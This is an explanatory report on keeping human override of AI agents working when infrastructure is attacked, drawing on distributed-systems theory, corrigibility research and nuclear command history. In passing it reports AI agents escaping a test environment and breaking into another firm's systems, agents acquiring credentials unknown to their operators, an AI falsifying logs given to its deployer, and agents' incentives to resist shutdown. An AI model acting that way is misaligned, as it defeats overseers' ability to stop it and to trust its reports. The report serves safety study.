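# Keeping human override of AI systems working when infrastructure is under physical or cyber attack

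## The parts of a human override and how an attack breaks them

A human override is the ability of authorised people to stop, correct or take over from a running AI system. It has become a practical concern with the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and use software tools to place orders, change records, send messages and adjust equipment. An override depends on electricity, network links, passwords and keys, and staff on shift. In a war, an enemy can damage or take over each of these.

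*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI and robots in critical infrastructure, distinguishes a system that must wait for a person's approval before a high-consequence action from one that runs by itself under a supervisor who can override it, either by interrupting it or by taking back control. If an attack cuts the link to the operator, the system that needs approval doesn't take the action because the approval never arrives, while the supervised system keeps running and nobody can interrupt it.

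### Six steps from noticing to confirming

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to schedule the pumps at its treatment works and buy chemicals. The agent's program runs on rented servers in a data centre 3,000 kilometres away, and the model that produces its decisions runs on the developer's servers at a third site. One night, drones and missiles strike the region around the data centre. The agent starts placing orders ten times the usual size and changing pump schedules without being asked, and the engineer on duty wants to stop it.

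A stop order is an instruction from an authorised person for a system to stop some or all of its activity. Overriding a system this way takes six steps: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, sending the order, authenticating it, carrying it out and confirming the result.

Noticing depends on the command channel, the links and equipment that carry orders to a system and reports back from it. Even in peacetime, noticing can take days. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Hugging Face ended the break-in while still unaware of who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to identify the agents as its own (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

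Someone with authority must decide whether to override the system, and they need facts that are scarce during an attack. An engineer on duty at night may be unable to answer any of the questions that *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists for a shutdown order: where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify the result.

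The order then travels over the command channel. If that channel has failed, the order goes over an out-of-band channel, a separate route that does not rely on the network being managed, such as a satellite phone call to the data centre's night staff.

The last part is authentication, the check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. But in wartime, a stricter check may turn away the real engineer because their key is in an evacuated office.

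Someone else often has to carry out the order. Feldgoise and colleagues call the people with technical control over a given switch "intervention owners", and point out that they may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. They mostly have to stop ordinary software. When a model is asked to send an email, it only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Perez concludes that revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the program whatever the model produces. People can rely on this only while they know every credential the agent holds. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that agents have already acquired and used accounts and access tokens unknown to their operators.

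The last step, confirming the stop, is easy to leave out. If an attack cuts the cable, an engineer at their desk can't tell whether the agent has stopped or is still running.

### Destruction, disconnection and intrusion

An attack can harm this chain by destroying parts of it, by separating them, or by getting inside.

Destruction, the loss of equipment or staff, can break any step of an override. Losses at the deciding and carrying-out steps are probably the hardest to recover from, because a company can reroute traffic more quickly than it can replace the one person with the authority to order a halt or the technician with access to the machine room. Destruction may also stop the agent, but only if everything that ran it was in the destroyed building. Cloud customers keep backups in other regions so that their services survive such a loss, and those backups could also restore an agent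 that its operators wanted stopped.

In a disconnection, people and machines are intact, but the links or the power between them have failed. Noticing, sending and confirming break, as does authentication if it relies on a distant server. Deciding and carrying out remain possible, since the engineer can still decide and a technician at the data centre could still shut down the server, but neither can reach the other. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A regional power cut could therefore disable the phones while the agent keeps running.

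An attacker who breaks into the override chain can block orders at the sending step, forge orders that pass authentication, or take over the equipment that should carry them out. False readings undermine noticing, deciding and confirming all at once. An intrusion can be harder to detect than a severed cable because all six steps may still appear to work. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) treat this as a question of whether humans, the AI or adversaries control outcomes in a compromised system. In their example, an adversary has tampered with the documents that an AI assistant consults at an electricity grid operator. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a human operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it, even though their formal authority has not changed.

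The attacker can also be the AI system itself. Colgan and colleagues describe an AI system that gives its own deployer falsified logs so that nobody concludes anything is wrong. An operator under attack who sees strange readings may have no quick way to tell whether they come from a misbehaving agent, a hostile intruder or a damaged sensor, and each requires a different response.

Having many backups helps less than it seems to, because a single event can disable several safeguards that were meant to be independent. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, a strike on one substation could take down the main link, the spare link and the mobile phone mast. In peacetime, engineers can treat many such coincidences as rare. Colgan and colleagues argue that this assumption fails against a capable AI system, which could deliberately cause several failures at once. It also fails against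 a human enemy, who could do the same.

### Six places to halt an agent

A halt order that arrives intact must still take effect somewhere, and Perez lists six places where it can act on a running agent. Different parties usually control these places, and a halt at only one of them leaves something running.

| Site of the halt | Who usually controls it | What the halt leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model (its production of new output) | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
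| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer, here the water company | The program may retry, switch to another tool or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The model stays available to other callers, and the program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests to its tools already under way |
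| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who may acquire chips, so chips already in use run on |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects in outside systems remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

The list is not exhaustive. Perez adds that the July 2026 incident exposed another site, the shared software repository the agents used to pass messages to one another.

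The water company in the example controls the tool interfaces and perhaps the program's server. At the other sites, it must persuade other firms to act, some of them in a region under attack. Control can also pass to someone who is not on any contact list. After objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, the fire department shut off the power and the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore them, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. The sites also differ in how much else a shutdown disrupts. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting a whole data centre, which takes down every other customer in the building.

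Halting the agent at any site does not undo what it has done. By the time the engineer's stop command takes effect, the oversized chemical order is already in the supplier's system and a lorry may be on its way. Messages, payments and database changes also persist. Reversing them means contacting each recipient separately over the same damaged networks, using logs that an abrupt power cut may have destroyed.

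### When neither stopping nor continuing is safe

Contact may fail before any order gets through, so designers have to decide in advance what a system will do on its own. They usually aim for a safe state, a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm.

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when it loses power, signal or contact. Many lawnmowers, for example, stop the blade when the user lets go of a bar. A fail-operational system keeps doing its essential work after a failure, perhaps in reduced form. A car with two separate brake circuits can still stop when one of them leaks, though over a longer distance. In a fail-deadly system, losing contact with command triggers or permits a destructive action. The serious examples are military, but a mild everyday one is the courier's cash box that stains the banknotes inside if nobody returns it to the van in time.

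Stopping is the easy choice for a lawnmower. Perez contrasts simple machines like this with a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. An abrupt halt can cause the very release the process was meant to prevent, so the plant has to shut down in a set order. Other tasks happen too fast for a person to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on an electricity grid within milliseconds, where a halt would remove protection that no human could replace in time. The water company's agent is somewhere in between. If it stops, the pumps may stand idle and a town may lose its water, but if it continues, it keeps making bad decisions with nobody watching. Manual fallback, which means running equipment or a service by hand without the automated system, resolves this dilemma only if the company still has people at the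 works who know how to do it.

Deciding whether an agent should stop or carry on when it loses contact is harder when an attacker might cut the link. Anyone able to cut it can shut off the water if the agent is set to stop, or prevent the engineer from stopping the agent if it is set to carry on.

Designers try to reduce this problem with partial measures. A degraded mode is a reduced set of actions that a system may still take after losing contact or reliable data; the agent might keep the pumps on the last schedule that a human approved but place no new orders. An expiring permission is authority to act that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it; the right to buy chemicals might end each midnight. Perez cites proposals to apply the same idea to AI chips, which would stop working unless their licence keys were renewed periodically. An expiring permission gives operators time to restore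 contact, but an enemy who can block the renewal for long enough still causes the shutdown.

### Why the evidence is indirect

As of early December 2026, no public account appears to describe a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models) whose override failed under wartime attack. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres of the technology company Yandex, the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the campaign as seemingly aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes lasting disruption to AI chatbots, Yandex's virtual assistant, banking and ride-hailing. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), published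 in November, presents the strikes as a further blow to an industry already short of chips and electricity. All three reports concern the loss of services people wanted, rather than an AI that its operators tried and failed to stop.

That silence is weak evidence that nothing of the kind has happened. The three Russian companies have disclosed little about the damage, according to Fortune, and armed forces would have even less reason to publish a failure. The public record contains loss of control and wartime attacks on data centres only as separate events. Agents escaped control in July 2026 outside any war, and data centres were attacked in October with no reported loss of control.

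The evidence therefore has to come from neighbouring fields. Mathematical theory sets limits on what any exchange of messages can achieve over a broken or hostile channel. The longest practical record comes from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that link leaders to nuclear forces, whose designers have always had to plan for an enemy trying to cut those links. Incident reports cover attacks on industrial control systems, strikes on data centres and network failures, though the equipment affected is seldom an AI agent. Drones and driverless cars show what machines do when they lose contact. Controlled tests and exercises can show how current AI models respond to a stop order, though not under real attack. Design studies propose AI that stops when contact is lost. Surveys of AI incidents and of the law record how often anyone has stopped a harmful system and who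 had the power to do it.

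## Theory of stop orders over broken or hostile channels

The two generals problem, the oldest mathematical limit on stop orders, concerns the last step of an override, which is confirming that the order took effect.

### Why no exchange of messages gives certainty

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a time of attack. He can't tell whether the messenger got through, so he won't move until he hears back. The second general sends a confirmation, but he can't tell whether it arrived, and he knows the first won't attack without it. He therefore wants a confirmation of his confirmation, and the first general, who has to send it, then has the same doubt.

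Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber proved in 1975, using gangsters as their example, that no number of confirmations can guarantee that two parties act together if any message might be lost. Jim Gray gave the problem its military name in 1978, with generals in place of the gangsters. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a short version of the proof. Suppose some finite exchange of messages guarantees that two generals attack together, and take the shortest one. The sender of the last message gets no answer to it, so he attacks whether or not it arrives. The scheme has to work even if that message is lost, so its receiver must attack without it too. The generals could therefore leave the last message out and have a shorter scheme that works. This contradicts the assumption that they started with the shortest, so no such scheme exists. The problem arises even if the enemy captures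 no messengers, because the generals have to allow for the possibility.

The water company would face this problem when handing control back to people. Suppose the engineer wants the agent to stop scheduling the pumps and a crew at the works to take over by hand, both at 2 a.m. If the agent stops but the crew doesn't take over, nobody is running the pumps. If the crew takes over while the agent is still scheduling, people and software send conflicting commands to the same machines. No procedure can make both sides certain that the other will switch when they communicate over a link that may drop messages.

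This result rules out only certainty on both sides at once. A stop order can still arrive, and the data centre can obey it without any confirmation. Sending extra copies improves the odds. If each copy independently has an even chance of getting through, ten copies all fail only about once in 1,000 attempts. If a truthful confirmation arrives, the engineer knows that the data centre has the order. A designer can therefore choose which side is left uncertain. If the crew takes over only after hearing that the agent has stopped, the two never control the pumps at the same time, though the pumps may stand idle for a while.

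### Permissions that lapse in silence

A time limit can sometimes end a permission when a message revoking it can't get through. *Leases* (Cary Gray and David Cheriton, 1989) proposed granting rights that expire after a set time, for use in office networks where workstations keep copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file can reread its copy during those ten seconds without contacting the server, but after that it has to check with the server. When someone wants to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it can't reach one of them, it waits until that lease expires and then makes the change.

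An expiring permission for an AI agent, or a renewable licence for a chip, works the same way. If the link fails, the operator knows when the agent's authority ends without hearing from the agent. A cut-off agent can keep acting for at most the remaining term plus the error between the clocks. If the operator renewed a ten-minute permission just before the cut, and the clocks agree to within five seconds, the limit is ten minutes and five seconds. In the file system, the workstation subtracts an allowance for clock error and delivery time from its own term, so it gives up the lease early rather than late.

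Leases also help when the control room itself fails. Gray and Cheriton point out that a server restarting after a crash needs only the length of the longest lease it granted, and it waits that long before changing anything. A backup control room that had lost every record of an agent's permissions could do the same.

Shorter terms require more renewals, which add traffic. For files, the added traffic was small. In an analysis based on recorded file use, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked every time, and total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. For an agent that runs pumps, needless stops are probably a bigger problem than traffic. With a ten-minute permission, any outage longer than ten minutes stops the agent, even if the agent is working properly. A permission that lasted a day would survive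 most outages but give a misbehaving agent up to a day to act.

The guarantee holds despite lost messages and crashed machines, but it depends on the clocks working correctly. A holder whose clock runs slow will keep using a lease that the server regards as expired. Gray and Cheriton considered clock faults much less common than crashes or broken links. That assumption is reasonable for an office network but less so for one under attack. The holder also has to stop when the lease expires. A program that resists being stopped might not, so the operator should put the check in equipment that the agent doesn't control, such as the gateway through which it places chemical orders.

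### Forged and contradictory orders

In the two generals problem, both generals are honest and only their messengers fail. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies the reverse case, in which every message arrives but some participants lie. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also talk to one another. Any of these participants, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

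Consider a control room that sends orders to two sites, A and B, which run parts of the same agent and have to act alike. If an intruder controls one of the three and a site can misreport its orders, no procedure can guarantee both that honest sites act alike and that they obey an honest control room. Suppose site A receives "continue" from the control room, while site B reports having received "stop". An intruder at site B may be lying, or an intruder in the control room may have sent the two sites different orders. Site A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. It has to continue if the control room is honest, so it will also continue if the intruder is in the control room. By the same reasoning, site B must obey the "stop" it received. An intruder in the control room can therefore make two honest sites do opposite things.

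Adding a third site solves the problem. Each site relays what it heard to the other two, and all of them follow the majority. Two honest sites then outvote a lying one. If the control room is lying, the three sites still hold the same set of reports and so reach the same decision. In general, tolerating *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 participants, so four for one traitor and seven for two. The number of messages rises from nine with four participants to more than a hundred with seven. Looser agreement, such as acting within ten minutes of one another, doesn't reduce the number of participants needed.

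Digital signatures make the problem much easier. A signature is a piece of data that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. Site B can no longer invent an order, because it can't produce the control room's signature. If the sites find two contradictory orders that are both properly signed, they know the control room is at fault and apply a rule agreed beforehand. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the loyal participants can agree however many traitors there are. In their solution, participants retreat by default when no order arrives. An operator of AI agents could make stopping the default, provided that stopping is safe.

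Some of the remaining assumptions are doubtful in a war. The loyal participants must be able to reach one another through a chain of other loyal participants. Their clocks must roughly agree, since they can detect a missing message only when a deadline passes. Orders also need serial numbers, because an old order still carries a valid signature. Most seriously, an intruder who takes over the control room and its keys is a traitorous commander in the theorem's terms. The sites will then all obey the same order, but the intruder may order them to keep running.

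### How many routes survive an attack

Signed orders still need a surviving route. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, simulated attacks on a grid of 324 communication stations for RAND, an American research institute. He measured the share of stations that survived and could still reach the largest group of survivors. A network with a redundancy of one has just enough links to connect all its stations, and a redundancy of two doubles that number.

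Baran found that when a network had about three times the minimum number of links, even very heavy attacks cut off few stations beyond those they destroyed. He concluded that three or four times the minimum was enough and that further links added little protection. Nuclear command networks have also relied on redundant routes. Baran's networks, however, withstood increasingly heavy attacks only up to a certain level and then broke apart quickly. A network that has survived moderate damage may therefore be close to collapse.

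Baran found that links could be out of service half the time with little harm, as long as every station was intact and could send a message along any path that still existed. He compared this with a network in which each pair of stations had three separate paths chosen in advance. That network lost many more connections, even when its stations or links were only slightly unreliable. A firm that relies on a main line, a spare line and a satellite phone has this weaker kind of backup.

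In the simulated attacks, every station had the same independent chance of being destroyed. Baran treated this as a worst case because a concentrated attack seemed to require so many weapons. To cut a network in two across 32 links with 90% confidence, an enemy would need 288 weapons, each with a 50% chance of destroying its target. The enemy would need fewer if the 32 links ran through one building or drew power from one substation.

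### When backups fail together

Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, had already stated the condition for redundancy to pay off. Each added element can bring an exponential gain, but only if the elements fail more or less independently. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate what happens when they don't. The model divides a channel's failures into those that affect it alone and a shared fraction, β, that disables every channel at once. If each of two channels fails with probability *p*, both fail together with a probability of about

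β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If two command channels each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent (β = 0), both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures are shared (β = 0.1), both fail together about 1 time in 1,000, or roughly ten times as often, mostly because of the shared failures. A third channel would hardly help, because the shared failures would disable it too. Finding and removing something the channels have in common can therefore improve reliability more than adding another link.

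An attacker can raise the fraction of failures that are shared by choosing targets that both channels depend on. If half of failures are shared, the two channels fail together about 1 time in 200, and if all are shared, the second channel adds nothing. The single-channel failure rate of 1 in 100 is also likely to rise, because it is a peacetime figure and the operator needs the channel during an attack. Peacetime reliability figures are best read as an upper limit on how reliable a pair of channels will be in a war.

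### AI that accepts being switched off

The discussion so far has assumed that every loyal recipient of a valid order obeys it. A capable AI agent may have a reason to disobey a stop order, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Theorists have tried to design agents that lack this reason. Perez sees real progress in the engineering work on resistance to stopping, but no robust solution yet.

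*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that aims to serve a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to the human, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth +1 on average. Waiting is worth +3 on average, because a human who knows the action's value will allow it only if it is worth +6. The paper proves that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

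The advantage of waiting for the human depends on the stop order carrying information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human's switch with lightning, which shuts the robot down regardless of whether the action was good. If chance alone blocked half of all proposals in the example, waiting would be worth only +0.5 and the robot would do better to act at once. In their model, the human's choice always reaches the robot and no signals are forged. In a real system, damage and forgery would make the stop signal more like lightning. If such a robot believed that most of the stop orders it received came from the enemy, it would have less reason to avoid disabling its switch.

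Human error has a similar effect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the robot defers less if the human is irrational or the robot is overconfident, and an exhausted engineer reading false displays may well look irrational. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can reduce the robot's incentive to wait. An attack that blinds one side more than the other could therefore shift that incentive in either direction.

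Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked whether interruptions distort what an agent learns. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, some learning methods still learn the best behaviour for the task, as if nobody had interfered, provided the frequency of interruptions is limited. In this model an interruption forces the agent to change its behaviour, so the model does not cover stop signals that fail to arrive. An attack that triggered constant interruptions might also exceed the frequency limits.

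Thornley (2025) explains why it is hard to design a useful agent that won't interfere with its own shutdown. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates the argument, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley proposes an agent that compares only courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it has no reason to give anything up to run longer. Unlike the off-switch game, this doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goals.

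*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that such an agent may perform worse, and that the agent treats a very small chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as a certainty. The second objection matters more on a damaged network, where failed commands are no longer rare.

Benavoli and colleagues rank the shutdown instruction above the task absolutely. If an agent instead added the value of obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task would outweigh the order. They call the ranking "lexical" because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. The agent prefers to be off if the human has just said "shut down" and on if the human has just said "don't shut down", so it has to know which instruction the human gave. If a stop order goes missing, the agent still has only the old instruction to stay on.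 If it accepts a forged order, that order outranks everything else, so authentication matters more the more obedient the agent is.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how widely the difficulty applies. It argues that agents which care about human preferences won't be indifferent to evading an explicit shutdown request, and that many will want to shut down once asked, because ignoring the request risks a catastrophe. The argument doesn't apply to agents that care little about human preferences, and even a caring agent needs to know that someone has made the request.

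The surrounding infrastructure gets less attention than the stop signal. The off-switch game gives being off a value of zero, but this only sets the scale, so the model can include a shutdown that leaves a town without water, as long as the person at the switch knows that it would. *Core Safety Values* proves that accepting correction and producing a net benefit are logically independent, so an agent could obey every order and still leave people worse off. Carey and Everitt (2023) come closer to the water company's problem. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, they require an agent to shut down when asked, keep the human informed enough to ask when shutdown would be beneficial, and ensure that shutting down does no harm. The water company's agent would therefore have to leave the pumps in a safe state before it stopped, using whatever links and equipment still worked after the attack.

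## The historical record of nuclear command

Since the 1950s, nuclear planners have worked on what a force should do when its orders stop arriving, a problem similar to the water company's.

US nuclear forces operate under an "always/never" requirement, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe as a balance between two opposed outcomes. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the President orders, whatever the conditions, but no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the President's authority. A lock that stops a thief from using a weapon also stops a loyal crew that never received the code. Allowing more officers to give the order increases the chance that one of them survives a strike on Washington to give it, but also the chance that one gives it wrongly.

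### What each arrangement does in silence

In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US long-range bomber force, wanted its aircraft off the ground before an attack could destroy them, even though the warning might be false. It therefore separated take-off from attack. Crews flew towards their targets through a point that varied by mission, which Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* called the "Fail Safe" point. Unless they received a further order, they turned round and flew home, as Fryklund reported in *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962), and leaders had at least two hours to check the alarm before sending that order. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, date this "positive control" of airborne bombers to 1954 to 1960.

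Positive control was fail-safe because bombers turned back if a jammed or wrecked transmitter kept the go order from reaching them. That weakened the "always" half of the requirement, since an enemy could prevent retaliation by silencing the transmitters. The protection also ended once a crew received the go order, and a crew that then lost contact would presumably have flown on. Nobody can recall or redirect a ballistic missile after launch, and it has no self-destruct mechanism, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

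Coded locks, which the US military calls permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, starting with weapons based in Europe. The locks are also fail-safe, because a crew without the code can't use the weapon. But if headquarters holds the code, it has to send it to the crew over the same damaged links as the order. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command disliked this dependence so much that for years it set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the officers responsible for ensuring that the missiles would launch when ordered had disabled a safeguard that civilians installed to prevent unauthorized use.

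Airborne command posts are fail-operational. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept an aircraft in the air around the clock with a general aboard, ready to take over if the ground headquarters stopped responding. Today the E-6B relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles, while the E-4B serves as a flying command centre for the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The United States also once had a radio transmitter on top of a missile, which would have broadcast launch orders from above the battlefield if nothing else could. Each of these systems keeps orders flowing after the ground centres are lost, but each is also one more place from which a launch order can come, so it needs its own checks against misuse.

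Declassified documents show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or had cut him off. This arrangement was fail-deadly because losing contact with the President permitted the use of nuclear weapons, although a person still had to decide to use them. An enemy could no longer prevent nuclear retaliation by killing the President, but a commander might have to act without knowing why contact had been lost.

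British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe. The commander opens this "letter of last resort" only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government, reportedly after checks that include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. According to published accounts, the letter may tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. The procedure is fail-deadly if the letter orders or allows retaliation and fail-safe if it forbids it. Officials destroy the letters unread when a prime minister leaves office, so an enemy has to plan for retaliation.

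The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, came closest to making a loss of communication a trigger for launch. Former Soviet officers described it after the Cold War, and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives the fullest popular account. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership considered a version without the duty officers and rejected it.

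Perimeter was fail-deadly, with a human step near the end. Its defenders argue that it made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once. Delegation rests on the same logic. An enemy who expects a loss of communication to trigger retaliation gains nothing by cutting the links. The argument depends on the enemy knowing about the arrangement, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

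### Two losses of contact

At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, a signal at Strategic Air Command's underground headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, showed trouble at the radar stations that watched the Arctic for missiles. Officers tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado and found those lines dead as well. According to Fryklund, who broke the story in the Washington Star four months later, this alarmed them because duplicate circuits were supposed to make it impossible to lose both connections at once. An equipment fault therefore seemed very unlikely, and the officers' confidence in their backups made the silence look more like an attack.

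General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, ordered his alert bombers around the world to the runways but not to take off. The lines came back after just over four minutes. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and half of its force was ready to go twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order.

The backup lines all ran through one point, where the fault occurred. Fryklund blames a design mistake and reports that the Pentagon would not publish the exact cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists, drawing on a 2013 history by Eric Schlosser, traces the failure to a single switch in Colorado belonging to AT&T, which had assured the government that the circuits were redundant. Some other accounts blame an overheated motor at a relay station. All agree that lines sold as separate shared a component, and SAC seems to have learned this only when the component failed.

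On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles. An Air Force spokesman said the outage lasted nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, citing the investigators' November 2010 report, puts it at nearly an hour. Early press accounts, including one relayed in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), blamed a power failure, but officials denied this.

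Investigators found that a replacement circuit card was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated in its slot. Five underground control centres take turns querying the missiles over buried cables, and one of them had begun transmitting out of turn. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the result to fifty people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews isolated the fault and moved all 50 missiles to a single centre, which normally runs ten. The same fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never adopted some of the fixes recommended then, including laying a straightedge across the cards after replacing any of them.

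The same magazine reported a panel discussion at which a former launch officer said he had seen contact lost with a single missile perhaps three or four times in 300 day-long shifts. If such losses were independent, they would never cut off 50 missiles at once. As in 1961, the failure had a shared cause, in this case the time slots on a common network.

The Air Force said there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch, and that an airborne control centre could have launched the missiles if the President had ordered it. But Blair pointed out, as the Union of Concerned Scientists reports, that the crews could no longer detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. The Air Force mentioned other safety and security systems, but the statements that Cronk and the magazine quote do not name one that could have cancelled a launch. The incident is the nearest thing in the public nuclear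 record to a lost override, and it did no harm because no launch attempt was under way.

### How people told a fault from an attack

In both cases people checked the sites by means that didn't depend on the broken link. In 1961, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the crew of a US bomber circling over Thule in Greenland radioed the radar station there and confirmed that it was intact. Fryklund doesn't mention the bomber and says only that the lines came back. In 2010 security teams with cameras inspected all 50 launch sites in person. Ruling out an intruder this way took several hours, much longer than repairing the fault.

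False warnings of attack posed a harder problem, because the equipment seemed to be working. In November 1979 a technician loaded a training tape into a live computer at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officials dismissed the warning after six minutes because satellites had not confirmed it. In June 1980 a failed computer chip produced two more false alarms, which commanders called off when the warning sensors showed no further signs of attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile due to hit Florida at 9:02 a.m., and NORAD dropped the alarm after 9:02 passed without an explosion. The overlapping radars that should have checked the report were switched off.

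In September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five US missiles. Tests showed that the satellite was working, and the duty officer had no independent way to check the report in time. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly on instinct and partly because he doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. The United States now requires two sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites, before its warning system reports an attack.

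Engineers who see strange readings from an AI agent also need a source of information that shares nothing with the suspect one. A phone call to the pump station is better evidence than a second dashboard fed by the same logs. Every one of the nuclear alarms was false, so a person who always guessed "fault" would have been right every time. These cases therefore can't show how well people tell faults from attacks. Nobody has tested the reverse error, in which staff dismiss a real attack as another glitch. Frequent false alarms make that error more likely. A State Department adviser complained in 1979 that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

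### The US system in 2026

The US nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) now has about 250 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, telephone lines and radio receivers. Cortino and Murphy call it a patchwork that grew over decades without an overall design. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to cost $154 billion to run and modernise from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service.

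The replacements cover most of the links an enemy would attack. New infrared satellites will take over missile warning, and new hardened communications satellites will carry orders. The E-4C will succeed the E-4B command aircraft in the mid to late 2030s. The E-130J will take over the E-6B aircraft's job of relaying orders to submarines, but not its job of launching land-based missiles. In late 2025 the Air Force was still looking for a successor for the missile-launch job. The old equipment was hard to maintain but mostly isolated. Cortino and Murphy warn that the military is moving nuclear communications onto internet-like networks that it may not have tested under every kind of damage.

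The system's reliability depends partly on its people, and the United States has a measure for this. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 instruction that he obtained under freedom of information law. It was issued by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which succeeded SAC as the headquarters for nuclear forces. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that a crew will receive a valid launch message and complete every step needed to commit a weapon in time. The period measured starts when the message is sent and ends when the weapon is released, and it includes decoding and authenticating the message and unlocking the weapon. The instruction also calls for missile test flights to begin, where feasible, with a practice launch message, so that they test the whole sequence.

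The instruction also sets standards for the radio links between airborne launch centres and missile silos. Connectivity of 99% over a year is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. Few operators of AI agents are likely to measure their stop procedures this carefully.

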